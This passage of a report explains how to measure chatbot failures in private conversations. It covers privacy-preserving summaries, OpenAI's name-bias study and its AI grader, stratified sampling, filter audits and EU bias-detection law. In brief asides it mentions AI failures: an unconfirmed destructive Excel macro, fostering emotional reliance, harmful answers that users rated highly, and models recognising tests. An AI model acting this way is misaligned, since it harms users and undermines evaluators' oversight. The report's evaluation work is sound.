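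The table was useful for common patterns. Chen and colleagues used 300 factual questions about WildChat, such as which of two kinds of request was more common. At ε = 1, an AI model answered 63% of them correctly from SHIP's results, 45% from those of the next best system and 6% from Urania's. The comparison favors SHIP, which is built to answer analysts' questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. The researchers also derived the correct answers from three-level categories like SHIP's own. SHIP scored lower with weaker privacy, at 53% for ε = 5 and 59% for ε = 10. Weaker privacy should not make answers worse, so differences of up to ten points between settings may be due to chance.

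These scores provide little information about very rare behavior. Chen and colleagues analyzed a random 2% of 838,000 WildChat conversations, or about 17,000, because their AI models could process only a limited amount of text. A behavior that occurs in 1 of 50,000 conversations would most likely not appear in the sample.

### Five topics reduced to one

Long conversations can lose most of their content even when every topic in them is common. Chen and colleagues tested SHIP on invented conversations that moved between subjects, with a weak privacy setting of ε = 10. In one, the user asked about a chemistry experiment, a court case and the career of Alexander Hamilton, and SHIP recorded all three subjects in the right order. In another, the user moved through five:

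1. reorganizing a computer program
2. recording petty cash and reconciling a bank statement
3. controlling a chemical reaction
4. asking a judge to dismiss a complaint
5. judging the bias of colonial archives

SHIP recorded only programming. The other four subjects left no trace.

This happens because SHIP treats the whole sequence as one category, and long sequences are almost always rare. With ten possible subjects and no subject twice in a row, there are 810 sequences of three but 65,610 of five. If all 10,000 conversations in the test set had covered five subjects, each sequence would have occurred 0.15 times on average, too rarely to pass any useful threshold. Counting each subject separately would keep the common ones but lose their order, which an evaluator needs to study failures that develop over a conversation.

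Clio's summaries also leave out parts of long conversations, but they tend to keep the most harmful request. SHIP's rule depends on how common a sequence is, not how serious its contents are. If the user had asked about an overdose instead of a court filing, SHIP could still have recorded only a conversation about programming.

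## Ways to evaluate private conversations responsibly

Evaluators can measure how a model behaves in private conversations without people reading them. OpenAI did this in October 2024 to test whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. An AI model graded answers to private prompts, the researchers worked with totals, and people checked the grader on public prompts. The same approach can work for conversations that a filter would otherwise remove, if evaluators sample them separately and weight them correctly.

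### OpenAI's study of users' names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers. They included only data that OpenAI was permitted to analyze this way, after software had removed identifying details. They kept only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

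ChatGPT then answered each prompt as if the user had a particular first name. The researchers chose names typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans, so they didn't need to know any real user's gender or race.

The grader, GPT-4o, compared pairs of answers to the same prompt. It decided whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. Some apparent stereotypes arise by chance. For example, a request for "ECE" projects could refer to early childhood education or to electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter will do the opposite. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

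net stereotype rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

In this example, the net rate is zero. If women's names got the education answer 60% of the time and men's names 40%, the net rate would be 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 20%.

At first, the researchers told the grader which group each answer was for. The grader called almost any difference between the answers a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. This supports the suspicion that a grader who knows a user is poor or ill may mark down safe advice.

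People recruited online rated pairs of answers to public prompts from WildChat and LMSYS, a similar collection. The gender check used 50 pairs.

| Comparison | Correlation between grader and people | Agreement on the direction of the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 41.8% |

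The grader was reliable on gender but much less so on race. In one pair, a user asked which languages ChatGPT spoke. The answer for "Rocio" listed Spanish and many others, while the answer for "Jenna" mentioned only English. On a scale from −1 to 1, the grader rated the pair 0.97, close to the maximum for a harmful stereotype, but the average human rating was −0.20.

On random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. It was highest for creative tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no significant differences in answer quality. These rates are for models that OpenAI has since replaced.

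The check on public prompts showed that GPT-4o, the grader, agreed with people about gender in conversations that volunteers were willing to publish, but it might do worse on private ones. Eloundou and colleagues also removed the few prompts that mentioned the user's name or revealed the user's gender or race. This made the comparison cleaner but left out cases such as a résumé with the applicant's name at the top, where a name could matter most.

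### Graders that look for unknown failures

The name study tested for a problem the researchers had defined in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a later OpenAI method that looks for problems nobody has identified yet. In conversations from users who allow it, AI judges look for signs that the user's mood has worsened, then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Conversations with these signs are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models.

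Sheahan published example conversations as paraphrases with direct quotes removed. In one, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user complained.

Stronger AI judges agreed more closely with human experts about how serious a problem was, with GPT-5 doing better than o3, and o3 better than o1. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this work. This is a good reason to repeat old checks of AI judges before relying on their results.

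This method can find new kinds of failure, but it can't estimate how common they are, because it starts from conversations that went badly for the user. It will also miss harmful conversations that users liked, such as the highly rated ones in Anthropic's study of disempowerment.

### Sampling sensitive conversations separately

To estimate how often a model fails, evaluators need to know each conversation's chance of entering the sample. Eloundou and colleagues capped each task at 20,000 prompts, so rare tasks made up a larger share of their collection than of ordinary use. They kept a separate random sample to estimate overall rates. Stratified sampling can provide estimates for both individual tasks and overall use from a single sample.

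The evaluator divides the traffic into strata, such as conversations that a detector flags as personal and those it doesn't, and samples at random from each. The evaluator then weights each graded conversation by the number of conversations it represents. In the invented example below, the detector flags 5% of a million conversations.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 950,000 | 50,000 |
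| Graded | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures found | 20 | 100 |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Conversations represented by each graded one | 47.5 | 10 |
| Estimated failures in all | 950 | 1,000 |

The estimated total is 1,950 failures in a million conversations, or 0.195%. The same estimate comes from weighting each rate by its share of traffic:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

Pooling the sample without weighting gives 120 failures in 25,000 conversations, or 0.48%. That is about two and a half times too high, because flagged conversations make up 20% of the sample but only 5% of traffic.

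The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, combines the uncertainty in each stratum:

√(0.95² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 20,000 + 0.05² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000) = 0.023 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.15% to 0.24%. A simple random sample of 25,000 conversations would have a standard error of 0.028 points, and would need about 35,000 to match the stratified sample's precision. The gain is larger for the sensitive conversations. A simple random sample would contain only about 1,250 flagged ones, so the standard error of their failure rate would be 0.4 points instead of 0.2.

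For a fixed number of graded conversations, the overall estimate is most precise when the number taken from each stratum is proportional to

share of traffic × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate))

Here the rule assigns about 4,700 of the 25,000 to the flagged stratum, close to the 5,000 in the example. The failure rates aren't known in advance, so an evaluator has to guess them from a small pilot or an earlier model. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

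An evaluator who mainly wants to know how a model treats people in distress should sample more of their conversations than this rule suggests. If only 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thinking, the evaluator could grade them all and give each a weight of one.

### When the detector makes mistakes

A poor detector does not bias the estimated overall failure rate, because the conversations it misses stay in the unflagged stratum, where they can still be sampled. Suppose 50,000 conversations are personal and 2% of them fail, while 0.1% of the others fail. The detector flags only half of the personal conversations, along with 25,000 that aren't personal.

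| | Personal | Not personal | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25,000 | 25,000 | 525 | 1.05% |
| Not flagged | 25,000 | 925,000 | 1,425 | 0.15% |

The weighted rate is still 0.95 × 0.15% + 0.05 × 1.05% = 0.195%, although its standard error rises from 0.023 to 0.027 percentage points. But an evaluator who assumes the flagged stratum contains all the personal conversations and no others will report a failure rate of 1.05% for them instead of 2%. If the developer had used the same detector to drop conversations, the measured rate would have been 0.15% instead of the true 0.195%, and nobody could have detected the error from the remaining sample.

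The overall rate becomes biased if the weights are out of date. Suppose the flagged share has risen to 8% because more people are asking about their health, but the evaluator still uses 5%. The reported rate will be 0.195%, while the true rate is 0.92 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 2% = 0.252%. The evaluator should therefore count flagged conversations over the same period, and with the same detector version, as the sample.

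### When the grader makes mistakes

Weighting can't correct a grader's mistakes. The table shows how different mistakes would change the result in the original example, where the true rate is 0.195%.

| Grader's mistake | Measured rate, not flagged | Measured rate, flagged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2% | 0.195% |
| Misses half of the failures in flagged conversations | 0.1% | 1% | 0.145% |
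| Fails 1% of the good answers in flagged conversations | 0.1% | 2.98% | 0.244% |
| Fails 0.1% of the good answers in unflagged conversations | 0.2% | 2% | 0.29% |

The last mistake has the largest effect, even though it looks the smallest, because it applies to 95% of traffic. Graders are more likely to miss failures in the flagged stratum, especially if masking has removed an age or illness that made the answer dangerous.

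If the evaluator knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake in a stratum, the rate can be corrected:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of failures found − false alarm rate)

For example, if the grader measures a failure rate of 1%, raises no false alarms and finds half of the failures, the true rate is 1% / 0.5 = 2%. The share of failures the grader detects is hard to estimate, because someone has to read conversations to find the ones it missed. At that 2% rate, people who read 500 random conversations from the flagged stratum will find about ten failures. If the grader caught five of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Some human reading is therefore unavoidable, and evaluators should ask for consent to it. The check also has to cover the sensitive stratum, because public prompts alone, as in the name study, may not show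 how the grader handles someone's real medical history.

### Auditing the conversations a filter removes

A developer with good reason to keep certain conversations out of its ordinary evaluation sample can still measure the effect of removing them. Before deleting anything, the developer records the reason for each removal and the language of the conversation. The same grader that judges the kept conversations then judges a random sample of the removed ones on the system where they are already stored, and only the counts leave that system.

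Suppose a developer removes 70,500 of a million conversations and finds a failure rate of 0.1% in the remaining 929,500. An audit of the removed ones might give these results:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Graded | Failures found | Estimated failures among all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 50,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Language the tools can't handle | 20,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 60 |
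| Signs of suicidal thinking | 500 | 500 | 35 | 35 |

Adding about 930 failures in the kept conversations gives a total of about 2,025, so the true rate is about 0.2%, twice the measured one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the personal-data filter. The filter for suicidal thinking hardly changes the total, but the audit shows that the model failed in 7% of the conversations this filter removes, which the developer would still want to know.

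Exact counts can expose someone if a group is very small, so the developer can add random noise before publishing them. Little noise is needed because adding or removing one conversation changes a count of failures by at most one. With differential privacy at ε = 1, the published count would be within about three of the exact count 95% of the time. A count of 100 might appear as 98 or 103. Random sampling already makes that count uncertain by about 19 either way, so the noise adds almost no uncertainty.

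Protecting a count is much easier than protecting a list of topics. With Urania's rule at ε = 1, a keyword that occurs in 20 conversations would almost certainly disappear from the report. A developer that has decided in advance to count a particular failure could report 20 cases as 18 or 22. Noise matters more for very small counts. The six failures in the second row might appear as three or nine, and a separate figure for each language could be mostly noise. The developer could combine languages or wait until it has several months of data.

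The developer can grade at most one removed conversation per person, so that people with several are protected as well as people with only one. It then has to give more weight to graded conversations from people who had more conversations removed, or the estimate will describe the average user instead of the average conversation.

The share of conversations removed is also worth publishing by reason and language, because a filter that removes 7% of conversations overall might remove 3% of those in English and 60% of those in Hausa. With that breakdown, a Hausa speaker could see that the published failure rate is weak evidence of how often the AI fails in Hausa.

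An audit shouldn't include people who have refused to let the developer use their conversations for this purpose. The developer can count their conversations and report a range for the failure rate instead. If they account for 2% of all conversations and the failure rate in the rest is 0.2%, the overall rate is between 0.196% and 2.196%. The range is wide because the failure rate in the excluded conversations is unknown. The grader must also be able to read the removed conversations. If a developer removed conversations in a language because its tools handle that language badly, native speakers will have to check the results.

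### Consented panels and donated histories

Outside researchers can ask people to donate their conversations instead of relying on the developer's logs. They can read these conversations, grade them again with a better model and, if the donors agree, share them. Donated histories also show what a user told the chatbot earlier, which can reveal that an answer was riskier than it looked.

In OpenAI's comparison of WildChat with its own traffic, Sheahan and Carroll also tested how well volunteered conversations rank models. For each kind of failure, they ranked five OpenAI models by failure rate, once using WildChat and once using OpenAI's traffic. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Volunteered conversations can therefore help show how models differ, but they aren't enough to settle a close comparison.

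The main weakness of donated conversations is that volunteers choose whether to take part and what to share. A person may donate a year of conversations about recipes and homework but delete the ones from a week when they thought about suicide. Weighting the panel by age or country won't recover those conversations. Conversations also contain information about friends, partners and patients who never agreed to share it, so a donor's consent doesn't settle every privacy question.

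A developer could measure the first problem by inviting a random sample of users to join a panel. Among those whose settings already allow evaluation, an AI grader could compare failure rates in the conversations of people who accepted and people who declined. Sheahan and Carroll similarly propose that AI companies check public collections against their private data. Outsiders could then correct for known differences, but they would have to update the correction as models and users change.

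### Synthetic counterparts

A synthetic counterpart is an invented conversation that resembles a private one closely enough to test the same behavior. For example, a model could read a conversation about an overdose and write a new one with a different person, medicine and family situation but the same hints of danger. Researchers could then share the synthetic conversation and test every new model on it without exposing the original user.

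The close match between the Petri and WildChat rankings suggests that invented conversations can rank models sensibly. But OpenAI's difficult tests with simulated users did not predict that failures involving emotional reliance would become more common with GPT-5.4.

The main problem with invented conversations is that they can't show how often a failure happens, because their writers decide how many cases to include. Writers can also include only situations they have thought of or seen, and they would be unlikely to imagine, for example, the private code for self-harm that one of Ash's users invented. Models may also recognize the conversations as tests.

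Developers could check the invented counterparts by grading a model on both them and the original conversations inside their own systems. If the model failed in 2% of the originals and 1.2% of the counterparts, the counterparts would be too easy, and outsiders would know that scores on them were too optimistic. The developer would also need to check that rare details hadn't carried over from the originals, since the attack on Clio-style summaries showed that an instruction to leave out names isn't enough.

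### Secure access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can also study the original conversations without removing them from the developer's system. The evaluator sends the developer sampling rules and grading instructions, runs them on that system, and receives only privacy-protected counts. US rules for research on addiction records similarly let researchers publish only totals.

For AI models, access of this kind is still uncommon, and Anthropic's analyses for research partners and compar:IA's restricted dataset are exceptions.

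Secure access depends on the developer providing complete data. Unannounced deletions could mislead an outside evaluator, as they misled researchers who used the Medicare files. The evaluator could partly guard against this by recruiting volunteers who use the chatbot normally and keep copies of their conversations. The evaluator could then count how many of those conversations appear in the developer's system and check whether the missing ones have anything in common. The evaluator should also receive the total number of conversations before filtering, so that the audit table has to account for all of them.

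### The EU's exception for detecting bias

EU law prohibits organizations from processing special categories of personal data, which include data about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act created an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as certain tools for hiring or assessing credit. They could use the data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Ordinary chatbots are usually not high-risk systems, so the exception was of little use for evaluating them.

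This changed in 2026 with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it on July 8 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it entered into force on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It deleted Article 10(5) and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. Developers of other AI systems and models and organizations that deploy AI systems can now use the exception too, but only for bias that is likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article doesn't require these new groups to look for such bias.

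An organization that relies on the exception must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
2. It limits reuse of the data and applies advanced security and privacy measures, including pseudonymization.
3. It controls and documents access, and only authorized people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them access it.
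5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The final text is stricter than the European Commission's first proposal of November 2025, which required only that the processing be "necessary" or "necessary and proportionate". In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities supported the wider exception but asked lawmakers to keep the standard of strict necessity, which lawmakers did. The authorities also asked for examples of systems outside the high-risk list that could justify using such data. The adopted text mentions tools that assess applications for public permits and licenses.

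The exception covers bias in the sense of unfair or harmful differences between people, not the selection bias that a filter introduces. A developer could probably use it to test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to members of an ethnic minority. It is much less clear that it covers measuring how often the chatbot gives bad advice about suicide across all users. For that, the developer may need users' explicit consent or another exception. The name study assigned names to existing prompts to test for racial bias without recording any user's race, which suggests a way to reduce the need for sensitive data. The prompts could still contain information about someone's health.

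The fourth condition is also a problem for outside evaluators. A researcher who read the conversations would clearly be another party with access to them. Sending grading instructions and receiving only counts is easier to defend, but the regulation doesn't specify whether that is allowed. The fifth condition protects users but limits later research, since a developer that has deleted the conversations can't grade them again when a better grader becomes available.

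A second package, also called the Digital Omnibus, would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but it has not been adopted. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text, so as of December 2026 the existing GDPR still applies to evaluators.

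White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add an amendment setting standards for pseudonymization. A conversation with names replaced by labels would therefore probably still fall under the law if someone could identify the user. The Council also wants to make it easier to use personal data for training AI. Rudl (2026) argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the changes would often come at the expense of data protection. In *KI*, a response to a leaked draft, the privacy campaign group noyb objects to putting AI companies' profits ahead of fundamental rights. These criticisms concern training much more than evaluation, but they show why users might doubt a company that says it needs their conversations for safety.

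### Whether AI grading respects privacy

The privacy problem remains when a machine reads the conversations. Under EU law, automated analysis still counts as processing personal data, and the data protection authorities stress that the GDPR applies in full even when a developer relies on the exception for bias. An AI grader can also read a million conversations overnight, far more than a company would ever pay staff to read.

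Grading also creates new information about users. A user may have written only about sleeping badly and giving away some belongings, but the grader may label the conversation as showing suicidal intent. If the company stores that label with the account, the label could leak, a court could demand it, or another department could use it for another purpose. The user may not know that the label exists.

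Someone who asks a chatbot for help has not necessarily agreed to have the conversation used for evaluation, even though the developer's computers already had to process it to answer. The developer can limit the added risk to users by grading a sample of 5,000 conversations instead of all 50,000, keeping them where they are already stored, deleting each label after adding it to the total, and barring other departments from using the system. A small risk to each user remains.

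The EDPB and EDPS also recognize that avoiding sensitive data has risks. Using it creates risks for the people it describes, but undetected bias may create a wider risk for everyone whose data the system later processes, and even for society. The same reasoning applies to failing to detect dangerous medical advice or a bad answer to someone in crisis. It justifies limited measurement for a stated purpose, but not keeping a permanent psychological profile of each user, even if the developer also calls that safety monitoring.

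Users should also be able to refuse to have their conversations evaluated, even if their refusals bias the sample. Evaluators can account for the missing conversations by publishing the share of users who refused and the range of failure rates possible given that share.
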